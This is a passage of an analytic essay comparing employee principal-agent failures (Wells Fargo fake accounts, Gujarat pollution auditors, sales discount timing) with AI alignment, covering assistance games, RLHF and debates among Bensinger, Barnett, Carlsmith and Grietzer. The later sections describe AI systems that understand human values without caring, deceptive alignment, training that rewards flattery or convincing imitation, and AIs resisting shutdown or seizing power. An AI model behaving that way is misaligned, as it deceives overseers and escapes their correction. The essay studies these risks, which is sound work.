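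For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. He found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing the deal paid them best. He put the cost to the vendor at 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue, or $21,000 to $28,000 on an average-sized deal. He also tested whether the vendor was deliberately charging some customers less than others, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

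The salespeople almost certainly knew that the vendor preferred higher prices, so reminding them of this would not have changed their behaviour. They gained commission, and the vendor could not easily tell which customers would have paid more later.

But Larkin's findings concern prices and dates, not what the salespeople told their managers, so they are better evidence of gaming than of lying. A commenter on Kwak's article with 25 years in the industry objected that salespeople can rarely give a discount of more than 30 per cent without approval from above. In this commenter's experience, the main pressure for discounts came from executives who wanted good quarterly figures. If that was true of Larkin's vendor, some salespeople were doing what their managers asked.

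The sales managers a firm relies on to catch unnecessary discounts are also agents, and may have interests of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used sales records from 244 firms to study managers who were close to meeting a quota. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and to lower those salespeople's targets. Benson estimates that this interest explained 13 to 15 per cent of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas.

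The vendor may also have known about the cost and tolerated it. Kwak notes that steep commissions may make salespeople work hard enough to make up for what they lose through bad timing. He also suspects that experienced salespeople would see any new plan as an attempt to cut their pay. An employee might even take the pay plan as a statement of what the firm wants. This difficulty is more serious in the case of the sales targets at the American bank Wells Fargo.

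### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor is an outside delegate whom a regulator or investor relies on to report what goes on inside a firm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this system.

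Under the existing system, the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, but independent measurements showed that the true figures were typically higher. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit when 59 per cent were. The auditors therefore cleared at least 88 per cent of the plants that broke the limit.

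The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, whereas random measurement errors would have scattered them on both sides of the true values. Whoever produced the readings therefore knew what the limit was. Like the cutter's "2 to 4", the readings were no further from the truth than they had to be, since a reading of almost zero from a smoking chimney would have raised questions.

The auditors presumably won business from the plants by reporting false figures, since a plant that had to choose an auditor had little reason to choose a strict one. The regulator needed accurate audits, and no auditor could have thought otherwise, even if one could argue that the auditors were loyal agents of the plants, which paid for clean reports and got them. The regulator did not know what was coming out of the chimneys, and explaining the limit again would not have helped it find out.

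In the experiment, the researchers changed how auditors were paid and who assigned them to plants, and had some readings taken again independently. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely passed as compliant fell considerably. The plants in the new system also reduced their emissions. Their operators had known the limit too, and did more to respect it once they could no longer count on a false report. Because the researchers made these changes together, we cannot tell from the overall result how much each contributed.

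### Whether to keep the test secret

A principal who tells people less about her aims may make it harder for them to deceive her, but she also makes it harder for honest people to do what she wants. If the workshop owner refused to say how large a saving she was looking for, the foreman would have to guess which figure would put her off, but an honest foreman would not know which machines were worth telling her about. In Gujarat, a secret limit would have made it harder for auditors to invent a convincing reading, but a plant that wanted to obey the law would not have known how far to cut its emissions.

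The principal can often hide how it will check the agent's work instead of hiding what it wants. A regulator, for example, can publish its pollution limit without revealing which readings it will repeat. The auditor then knows what figure would satisfy the regulator, but not whether anyone will check what he reports against a second reading from the chimney.

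## Failures that do come from unclear or conflicting aims

The auditors in Gujarat knew the pollution limit, and the Indian teachers knew they should be in class. A legal limit and a school timetable are hard to misunderstand, but much of what organisations want is less definite. The argument from firms assumes that managers usually know what they want done and that employees usually know it too. Surveys of large companies give good reason to doubt both assumptions, at least for company strategy.

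### Managers who cannot name the priorities

Donald Sull of MIT Sloan and Rebecca Homkes of London Business School asked 11,000 executives and managers at more than 400 companies to list their company's top three to five priorities. Only a third could list the top three, according to London Business School's *Why senior managers can't name their firms' top priorities*. Even among people who had helped to develop the strategy, only slightly over half could. However, some respondents were attending a London Business School course on carrying out strategy, and companies that send people on such a course may have more trouble carrying out strategy than most.

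*No One Knows Your Strategy*, a later article by Sull and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review, described similar results from 124 organisations. Only 28 per cent of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could name three of the priorities when allowed five answers each.

One technology company in that research, which Sull and colleagues call Generex, had asked its senior leaders whether they understood its priorities, and 97 per cent said they did. When the researchers asked those leaders to list the five priorities, a quarter could name three and a third could not name any. Two members of the top team got none right, and the team's members listed eight priorities that were not on the official list.

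The Generex result is a reason for caution about surveys that simply ask people whether they know what their employer wants. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that 49 per cent of US employees strongly agreed in the first half of 2026 that they knew what was expected of them at work, up from 47 per cent but below the peak of 61 per cent in 2015. Many of the others may have agreed less strongly, and some of those who strongly agreed may have been as mistaken as the leaders at Generex. Employees were less sure what counts as exceptional performance. Under a third of leaders, and about one in five other employees, strongly agreed that they had a clear definition of it.

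The strategy surveys count against the premises of the argument from firms mainly for managers, whose work consists largely of choosing between projects. A packer can know which carton to take without knowing whether the supermarket's five-year priorities include opening more warehouses. The surveys also have little bearing on whether a waiter knows that he should not pocket the price of a drink. Sull and colleagues did not measure whether executives were committed to the priorities they could name, so some who passed the test may have ignored all of them.

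### Undecided, unspoken and disputed aims

An employee may not know what to do because the principal has not made up her mind, because she has not made her decision clear, or because several principals want different things. Preference discovery helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

Executives often leave their aims undecided to avoid a quarrel. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Turning Strategy Into Results* describes a large retailer with a priority called "focus on the fundamentals of the business", which covered cost cutting, the in-store experience, speed, and developing and retaining staff, among other things. A store manager who had to choose between cutting staff and serving customers faster could not have learned from that phrase which to do. A European bank added four priorities to a collection that already included nine corporate values, 20 promises to stakeholders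 and 120 performance indicators. Its confused employees ignored the new priorities and carried on as before. The bank's leaders had never said which aims took precedence, though from outside the employees' behaviour would have looked like disobedience. A good question from an employee might have prompted the leaders to decide, but until they did, they had no preference for anyone to discover.

The chief executive of Generex, by contrast, had settled on five priorities. They had not changed for two years, and she talked about them regularly. In the typical company Sull and colleagues studied, 51 per cent of the top team could list the company's priorities, but only 22 per cent of their direct reports could. Managers were more likely to know the priorities where bosses consistently explained why a team's goals mattered to the whole company. This is only a correlation, and companies whose bosses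 explain goals well may be better run in other ways. Still, preference discovery is the right remedy for this fault, because the priorities exist and a manager could learn them by asking.

When principals disagree, finding out what each wants only makes the disagreement clear. In a survey of 363 companies, nearly a third of managers said that their top executives pursued their own agendas or had split into factions. Sull and colleagues also compared each executive's list with the five answers the top team gave most often. Two-thirds of the team named at least three of those five in only 27 per cent of companies. An executive who named fewer than three may have known precisely what he wanted, but his colleagues wanted something else, and knowing their wishes would not have settled whose should prevail.

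### What no instruction covers

Suppose the supermarket manager has decided that packers should choose cartons with late dates, and has explained the rule to everyone. One evening, the cartons at the back of the shelf are leaking. Under the rule, the packer should take one, but he knows without asking that the manager would not want him to.

Nobody can write instructions that cover every such case. An agreement that did would be what economists call a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable contract that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why real contracts are incomplete. People cannot think of everything, and drafting terms for unlikely events is expensive. A court may be unable to check whether an event happened. The parties may also do better to leave a question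 open until they know more. Sometimes one party notices a gap but keeps quiet because raising it would reveal information worth money to them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the point with a worker paid for every box she carries across a room. Her contract does not mention vases, and there were none in the room when she took the job. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it. They say her contract has an *implied term* against breaking the vase, which comes from law and custom rather than anything the parties wrote. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, damage her reputation with other employers or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward depended only on moving boxes would knock the vase over.

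The worker has to recognise that people would object to a broken vase, and she has to care that they would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to do both, by predicting which actions a community would treat as wrong and assigning those actions negative value. They think writing a community's norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so the machine would have to work out how the community would react in each case, as the worker does. For example, the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those people. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need this kind of support from outside the system's designed reward.

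Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account partly supports both sides of the dispute. Much of what a principal wants is never put into words, so an agent has to discover far more than its instructions contain. That supports the view that learning what people want is a large part of alignment. But a robot could predict perfectly that people would be dismayed if it broke a vase in its path, and still break it if its objective gave their dismay no weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, but did not test, that designers could build in something like guilt, a loss that the system incurs whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful. Predicting that judgement is a form of preference discovery, and the loss gives the system a reason to comply.

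### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

Employees learn their employer's aims from what it pays for as well as what managers tell them, and the two can conflict. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), Kerr's update of his 1975 article, collects cases from armies, universities, hospitals and business.

The most detailed example concerns the claims department of an American health insurer. Its managers wanted staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and they measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but often accepted overpayments. Doctors' statements were often ambiguous, but writing to them for clarification would have delayed payment, and managers also wanted claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the department's motto, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

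The pay rises gave employees little reason to take more care. An outstanding employee got 5 per cent, an ordinary one 4 per cent, and one guilty of gross negligence 3 per cent. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. In Kerr's view, the firm hoped for performance but rewarded attendance, so it got attendance.

Kerr explains differences in obedience between American soldiers in the Second World War and in Vietnam in the same way. Soldiers in both wars wanted to go home alive. In the Second World War they went home when the war was won, so following orders helped them get home. In Vietnam they went home after a fixed tour regardless of how the war was going, and a soldier who refused orders was more likely to be sent for rest than to suffer for it. The army's aim was equally clear in both wars. Kerr admits to some oversimplification, and the wars differed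 in many other ways, so the example illustrates his idea but is weak evidence for it.

Most of Kerr's cases look like failures of motive. A professor who neglects his students to write articles knows that the university would like him to teach well. The insurance clerk's case is less clear, because if managers count complaints and delays but not overpayments, she may reasonably conclude that they care more about paying quickly and avoiding complaints than about accuracy. Kerr allows that such a conclusion is sometimes right. One of his four explanations for bad reward systems is hypocrisy, where the person who sets the rewards is getting what he wants and only claims to want something else.

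Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so an apparently inconsistent reward system may be wise. An insurer might well accept some overpayments in order to pay promptly. The clerk would then be serving one of the insurer's real aims, though nobody would have told her how many errors to accept to avoid a day's delay.

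Kerr thinks people also act for reasons other than reward. Some soldiers are patriotic, and some employees care about doing their work well whatever the pay scheme. But he calls an employer "only a fortunate bystander" if it gets good work without rewarding it.

### The false accounts at Wells Fargo

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products between 2002 and 2016. The bank admitted this in 2020 in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, under which prosecutors agreed not to bring charges if the bank met certain conditions. Counts for shorter periods are more precise but still uncertain. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm, reports 1,534,280 deposit accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that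 customers may not have authorised. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* reports up to 2.1 million unauthorised accounts.

The bank's written aim was to sell people what they needed. Its 2012 statement of values promised to "start with what the customer needs", and its annual reports repeated the idea. But the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set targets for the number of products sold and raised them nearly every year until 2013. Employees could check their progress on a scorecard updated daily, and some managers rang their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. By about 2010, people in various parts of the division thought the targets were far too high to meet by selling only products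 that customers wanted.

Thousands of employees met their sales targets through practices that the bank's staff called "gaming". Some forged signatures. Others moved customers' money into new accounts without asking, so that the customers appeared to have made real deposits and the accounts counted as funded. Some replaced customers' contact details with false ones.

The bank had tried to stop this long before the scandal became public. In 2002 the Community Bank set up a task force that introduced training and certification in honest selling. Cases of gaming nevertheless rose from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, nearly all of whom worked in branches. It paid regulators $185 million in 2016 and agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases. The directors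 dismissed five senior executives for cause and imposed more than $180 million in forfeitures and other pay penalties on senior leaders.

On one reading, the employees defied an aim they knew. Forging a customer's signature is obviously wrong, and the bank had also trained them on this. Some changed contact details partly so that the bank's satisfaction surveys would not reach the customer. They would have had little reason to hide the accounts from the bank if they had believed that everyone there wanted them opened. Employees had a strong incentive to open the accounts, since many believed that missing a target could lead to a worse review or the loss of their job. Those who misbehaved blamed this pressure more often than the bonuses.

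The other reading is that employees obeyed the aim their managers enforced. Wells Fargo admitted to the US Department of Justice that managers had explicitly directed or implicitly encouraged misconduct. Senior leaders of the division regarded bad accounts as a cost of doing business until about 2015, and they held up managers who tolerated misconduct as models of success. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep the share of funded accounts above 87.5 per cent, and reminded the manager of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100. Unfunded accounts are not necessarily false, but an employee in that district would have been right to conclude that her superiors would accept some worthless accounts in return for more sales.

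I think each reading is right about part of what happened. An employee who talked a customer into a useless second account was often doing what her manager asked, despite the bank's statement of values. Forgery is harder to see as obedience because the bank dismissed people for it, although some managers wanted the sales badly enough to encourage even unlawful methods.

The answer also depends on who counts as the principal. According to the directors' report, the Community Bank's leaders worked to keep dismissal figures from the board, which learned only from the 2016 settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people. If so, those leaders were agents deceiving their own principal, the board. The directors had an interest in giving this account, but the bank also admitted to prosecutors that the Community Bank's leaders had given the board assurances that played down the problem.

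The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to under 80 per cent in 2012, years after the training began, so teaching employees the rule had evidently not been enough. By 2016 the share was above 95 per cent, but by then the bank had slowed the growth of its targets and put more effort into catching offenders, so the recovery does not show which of the two mattered. The directors concluded that the only lasting remedy was to stop using sales goals to pressure staff. In September 2016 the bank announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches.

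### Would telling them have been enough?

The cases suggest a test for sorting failures: whether the agent would have done what the principal wanted if she had told him exactly what that was in the situation he faced, and he had understood and believed her. The test holds his pay, workload and chance of being caught constant. If he would have done it, the failure was one of discovery or communication. If he could have done it but still would not have, the failure was one of motive. If he could not have done it, as when a nurse's clinic has run out of the right drug, the failure was neither.

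The test identifies what the agent lacked, but the agent may also have needed things it already had. For example, a manager at Generex who would have followed the priorities if she had known them already had a motive to follow them.

| Failure | Would a clear statement of the aim have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Managers neglect priorities they cannot name | Often, provided the top team has agreed on some |
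| Health workers withhold rehydration salts because they wrongly think families do not want them | Yes, if it came from the family |
| Callers record pledges from people who refused | No |
| Teachers stay at home until their pay depends on attendance | No |
| Airline captains use more fuel than they need to until a letter announces a study | Impossible to tell |
| Bank employees forge signatures | Rarely |
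| Bank employees sell customers accounts they will not use | Impossible to tell |

The evidence does not show what overall percentage of failures comes from ignorance or from motive. In health care, ignorance explained a minority of the failures in Burundi, the DRC, Nigeria and China, but a large part in Ethiopia. Motive explains about half of the Indian teachers' absences. The strategy surveys suggest that ignorance is common among managers, but Sull and colleagues did not measure how much bad conduct it caused. Averaging the field studies would not give a reliable overall figure, because their workplaces are a biased sample.

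Even with better data, some failures would be hard to attribute to either unclear aims or bad incentives, because employees also infer what an organisation wants from what it rewards and punishes. Wells Fargo could have sent every branch a memo stating that it would rather miss a target than open one false account. But employees whose managers kept threatening anyone who missed the target would have had good reason to doubt it. To convince them, the bank would have had to stop the threats, which would also have removed much of their motive for opening false accounts.

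## What preference learning gives an AI system and what it presupposes

A memo from head office stating what it wanted would probably not have stopped the forgeries at Wells Fargo. For some agents, though, a clear statement of the aim would always be enough, and AI researchers have described such an agent in detail. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a formal definition of value alignment in which the machine lacks only information about what the human wants. Its model is an assistance game, and such games are the best argument for the view that alignment is a matter of discovering preferences.

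Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their machine with an employee. They cite Kerr on bad reward systems and Jensen and Meckling on the firm, and attribute the problem in firms to people having their own desires. In AI, they argue, misalignment arises "entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent", because designers who could characterise the right reward function could simply program it in.

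### How an assistance game works

A human and a machine act in the same environment. A number or set of numbers, *θ*, describes what the human wants, such as how much she prefers one product to another. The game then goes as follows:

1. Chance determines the starting state of the world and the value of *θ*. The human observes both, but the machine observes only the state. Each of them knows how likely every value of *θ* was beforehand.
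2. The human and the machine each choose an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), which depends on the state *s*, the human's action *a*ᴴ, the machine's action *a*ᴿ and what the human wants.
4. Each sees what the other did, the world moves to a new state, and they choose again.

The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards may count for less. The machine's strategy can depend only on the states and actions it has observed, not on the reward itself, so it has to infer from the human's behaviour which actions would produce more reward.

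The definition has hardly changed since 2016. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human and the robot take turns, but they still share a reward that only the human knows at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for this purpose. First, a robot that watched someone in the morning could adopt her desire for coffee as its own, which she does not want. They therefore gave the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and let it learn what that reward was. Second, the ordinary method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as she can, but someone who makes coffee efficiently shows a robot very little about where she keeps the spare supplies.

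In an assistance game, both players gain when the machine learns what the human wants, so she has a reason to teach it. In one example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, the most she can get in her own round. But the machine would learn only that she prefers staples, not how slight the preference is, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, a machine that expects her to teach will infer that she wants a mixture and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 in her own round and gains 4.1 in the machine's.

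Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from a demonstration on a grid, using 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot did better when the simulated human took an informative route than when she maximised her own reward along the way. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation needed to solve such games by an exponential factor and found that the human taught the robot in a similar way in larger games.

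### The motive that the model takes for granted

The shared payoff makes an assistance game a team problem. In the condition for compliance, *aG* + *pL* ≥ *c*, the machine gives the principal's gain full weight (*a* = 1) and gives up nothing by complying (*c* = 0). It will do what she wants, as far as it can work out what that is, even if nobody checks. Alignment reduces to preference discovery here, but only because the motive to comply is built into the model from the start.

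Suppose the machine's payoff were changed to one point for every item it produces, whatever the item is. It would always make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, because that earns it 100 points instead of 90. If *θ* is 0.9, the human values 90 paperclips at 81 and the mixture at only 50, but telling the machine her exact preferences would not get her the paperclips. If the machine also added her reward, multiplied by some weight, to its own points, it would switch to paperclips only when that weight was at least 10/31, or about a third, because it would lose 10 points and she would gain 31.

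If she liked paperclips and staples equally, she could not tell this machine from one that served her, because both would make 50 of each.

In the kind of robot Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, one part of the program estimates *θ*, and another picks the action with the highest expected value for the human given that estimate. A programmer writes the second part, which makes the robot serve the human. Nobody writes such a part for a large language model. Developers train the model to predict text and then to give answers that score well with human or automated judges, and whatever governs its choices comes from that training.

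For a trained system to have the motive that an assistance game assumes, its training scores must reward real service and not a convincing imitation. Even with perfect scoring, training may produce some other disposition that earns the same scores. If developers trained the office-supplies machine only with people who liked both products equally, a machine that maximised the number of items would get a perfect score. The developers might not discover the mistake until a customer wanted only paperclips.

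Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method for calculating the best pair of strategies assumes someone could program both players to coordinate, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They question how two independent players would come to coordinate, but express no similar doubt about giving the machine its objective.

### Representing a preference and acting on it

A system *represents* a person's preference if it contains information from which it, or someone using it, could predict what she would choose. The preference *governs* the system's choices if changing the system's estimate of what she wants would change what it does, in the direction she would want.

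The last condition is necessary because a deceiver's conduct also depends on what his victim wants. If the owner in Sialkot had cared about speed rather than leather, the cutter who lied about the new die would presumably have complained about speed. He had an accurate representation of the owner's preference and used it to frustrate him.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, separates discovering people's preferences from training the model to act on them. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The first stage alone does not change the language model's conduct. If a developer reversed the sign of the score in the second stage, the language model would learn to give the answers people liked least, although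 the reward model would predict their preferences as accurately as before.

The second stage can also fail when the first has succeeded, and better data about preferences will not always repair it.

### A genie that knows but does not care

In his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, responded to people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand an instruction to be friendly and would therefore follow it. He objected that an AI might understand the instruction perfectly and have no motive to follow it.

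In his argument, programmers write a goal for the first, fairly simple version of an AI, when nobody can define human values precisely. The AI then improves itself until it understands those values better than the programmers do. But it uses its existing goal to decide which changes to make, so its new understanding gives it no reason to replace that goal.

The programmers might try to avoid this by telling the first version to adopt better values as soon as it could understand them. Bensinger, quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, replies that this instruction must itself be written in code, and that nobody inside the machine already knows what the programmers mean by "friendliness".

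Barnett points out that the genie in this story devotedly pursues the goal its programmers wrote, so it is not disobedient, but it ignores what they meant. The packer's wish to go home early came from his own life, whereas the genie's independent interest came from its programmers' mistake.

The obvious objection is that developers do not build language models like this. A language model learns what people mean by "friendly" from an enormous amount of human writing, so no one has to define the word in code first. Developers can then use what the model has learned to train it further. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against principles written in English, and its judgements help to train the model.

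This objection defeats the argument from the order of events, at least for language models, because they now acquire the understanding before most of the training that shapes their conduct. The objection does not show that a model will act on a principle it understands. Later training still has to connect understanding to conduct, and only evidence about trained models can show how well it does so.

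### What GPT-4 showed

Barnett argues that GPT-4 should have reassured MIRI's writers. The argument depends on a distinction between understanding human values and solving what those writers called the value identification problem. An AI that merely understood our values might lie about them or refuse to answer. To solve the identification problem, researchers would need a function that returned the value of any outcome in a form they could use. They could then, at least in principle, attach it to a separate system built to maximise whatever function it was given. Barnett thinks GPT-4's readable judgements come close to providing such a function.

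Some evidence suggests that MIRI expected extracting human preferences to be difficult. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the example of the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The broom's objective leaves out almost everything else that Mickey cares about. Soares said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure that the part of the system that maximises was correctly connected to the learned values. GPT-4 is relevant mainly to the first of these problems.

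According to Barnett's summary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reply that understanding human values was never the hard part. Soares remembers people arguing that an AI could obviously learn about human values from Wikipedia and watching a few humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

On this view, the complexity of human values matters because training has to get all of it into what the system pursues. A model may predict people's judgements very well without pursuing anything they value. A defender of Barnett can answer that the system would need only a simple motive, to do whatever GPT-4 judges best. That motive is easier to describe than human values are, but developers must still produce a system that has it.

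Using GPT-4 as a value function also depends on its answers being honest. People can compare its judgements with their own on everyday questions, such as whether to rescue someone from a burning building by throwing her out of a window. If a more advanced model produced a plan too complicated for them to follow, they would have to trust its account of the consequences. A usable value function therefore requires some compliance from the model as well as knowledge.

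A year later, Barnett restated his view with less reliance on what people at MIRI had said. He recalls that around 2015 many people expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to a harmful extreme, and he argues that language models usually do what users intend. Because this claim is about conduct, it is stronger evidence than GPT-4's answers to ethical questions, although models have also broken instructions they could state. If Barnett is right, training has given these models something that works like a motive to follow ordinary requests. His observation does not suggest that knowing human values would have been enough to make them comply without that training.

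### Human concepts as possible motives

Knowledge may still make the right motive easier to produce. In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that language models have to learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". He accepts that a model could know these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to structure its motives.

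This directly answers MIRI's example of contraception. Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not make people want to maximise their genetic fitness because until recently they had no concept of it. By contrast, training can reward a model for honest answers when the model already has a concept of honesty. Carlsmith also thinks it notable that fairly basic training methods have produced good behaviour that extends to some situations unlike those in training.

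But the same human writing also contains the concepts of flattery, passing a test and appearing honest. A model that understands people better can more easily represent many possible goals, including ones its developers do not want. The outcome depends on whether training favours honesty over alternatives that would earn similar scores. Carlsmith's argument gives a reason to expect that some human concept will shape the model's motives, but a weaker reason to expect that it will be the right one.

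He finds it plausible that current training methods will leave powerful AIs with strange motives. He is less alarmed by this than Yudkowsky and Soares are because he wants developers to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power or resist being shut down, rather than one they could safely leave in charge of the long-term future. Such an AI could have quite imperfect values and still be safe, if it refused these opportunities in every dangerous situation it actually met.

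### The Berkeley Model and its critics

The idea that a machine must learn human values in full has had influence well beyond the study of assistance games. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI's effects on human autonomy, calls it the "Berkeley Model of Alignment". He associates it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s. In this model, an advanced AI either has a human utility function or is motivated to take over from humanity. Teaching AIs human values is then effectively necessary to prevent a takeover and effectively sufficient for a good future.

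Grietzer rejects both claims. He observes that we manage to be kind and helpful to our friends without fully knowing what they care about or what they plan to do with their lives. So it seems an agent can behave well without learning everything a person values. The comparison has limits, since a friend usually has little power over us and can ask before doing anything drastic. But an AI that asked and waited for an answer would also need to know less about us than one that acted without asking, which fits Carlsmith's emphasis on following instructions.

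Grietzer cites work on deceptive alignment to argue against the claim that value learning is sufficient. A deceptively aligned system behaves well during training to serve another goal, so it could understand human values without caring about them. This objection is decisive if "learning a human utility function" means representing it. If it means adopting the function as an objective, as Grietzer's description of an AI "possessing" it suggests, then a system that ignored human values would not have learned the function. The Berkeley Model is more plausible on this second reading, but teaching an AI values then includes the difficult work of giving it a motive to act on them.

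Grietzer also doubts that developers can choose a method for instilling values before deciding which values to instil, because a training method that works well for one value may work badly for another. The AI products people use combine a language model with further training, prompts, plug-ins and an interface. A test of the language model alone could show that it models human values accurately, but the product's behaviour would still depend on how its parts work together.

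He concedes that the assumptions of the Berkeley Model are less dominant in technical research than they used to be, but thinks they still shape discussion of AI safety strategy.

### Preferences are still hard to learn

Discovering preferences is still an unsolved problem, even for a machine whose only goal is to satisfy them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier research on assistance games as limited to small, artificial worlds, mostly with about ten or fewer possible sets of preferences. Its own environment allows roughly 10⁴⁰⁰, which is closer to the variety of goals people bring to a real assistant.

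Such games can be hard to play well even though the human and the assistant share a reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact many times. The human knows something about the world that the assistant can only infer from what she does. Over many rounds, the paper's algorithms achieve an average reward of at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the pair could have earned with the best strategies in hindsight. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. This limit applies to guarantees across all such games, so an assistant may do much better in a particular one.

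An AI system built to satisfy a person's preferences can also fail because its designers left out something that person cares about. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, analyses a robot that sometimes departs from a person's orders to serve her better than obedience would. If the robot's model of her preferences omits something that matters to her, it will keep making mistakes indefinitely. For example, if the model allows her to care only about paperclips and staples, the robot will never learn from her behaviour that she also minds the noise.

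People themselves are a further obstacle, because they often describe their preferences badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. One copy received a person's instructions and another received the person's 13 choices. Ellis and Huang then compared the decisions of each copy with what the person chose in 13 new pairs:

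| What the AI agent received | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

People's own written instructions improved results by only 6 percentage points over no information. Two well-chosen examples of their earlier choices did as well. People could show their preferences through choices but found them hard to put into words. Writing itself was not the main problem, since Claude's written version of those preferences did nearly as well as the choices themselves.

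Many people also misjudged which kind of information would serve them better. When one copy of the agent was more accurate than the other, only 56 per cent chose to rely on the better one, which was not significantly different from guessing.

The AI agent had nothing to gain from choosing one lottery over another, so these were failures of discovery and communication like those of the Generex managers. Even so, agents given the same information used it differently. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and gave each model both the written instructions and the earlier choices. When the two sources favoured different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from how the companies trained their models. The models may have judged differently which source was better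 evidence of what the person wanted, but in either case their training affected whether they followed her instructions.

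## The reply that AI agents have no interests of their own

The AI agents that chose lotteries for other people often chose the wrong ones, but nobody would accuse them of shirking, because they had nothing to gain from either lottery. Many people would say that AI agents in general have nothing to gain, and would reject the comparison with employees for that reason. They would argue that the packer was tired and wanted to go home, while software has no such motives.

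Kolt gives a careful version of this reply in *Governing AI Agents*. Economists and lawyers design incentives to harness an agent's self-interest, which he calls "arguably absent" in AI agents. Inyoung Cheong's *AI agent agency* describes a common belief that AI agents are more loyal than people because they have no self-interest, are always on and do not get tempted.

The reply combines four claims, which affect different parts of the condition for compliance, *aG* + *pL* ≥ *c*. Here *a* is the weight the agent gives to the principal's gain *G*, *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is what the agent loses if caught, and *c* is what the agent gives up by complying.

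| Claim about the AI system | What it would mean for the condition |
|---|---|
| It has no fatigue, leisure or household | Complying costs it nothing, so *c* is zero |
| Its maker builds it instead of hiring it | The maker can choose *a* and *c* directly |
| It has no life outside the task | Nothing competes with the task, but the system also has little to lose, so *c* and *L* are both low |
| It wants nothing at all | *a*, *L* and *c* are all zero |

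### Tiredness and time off

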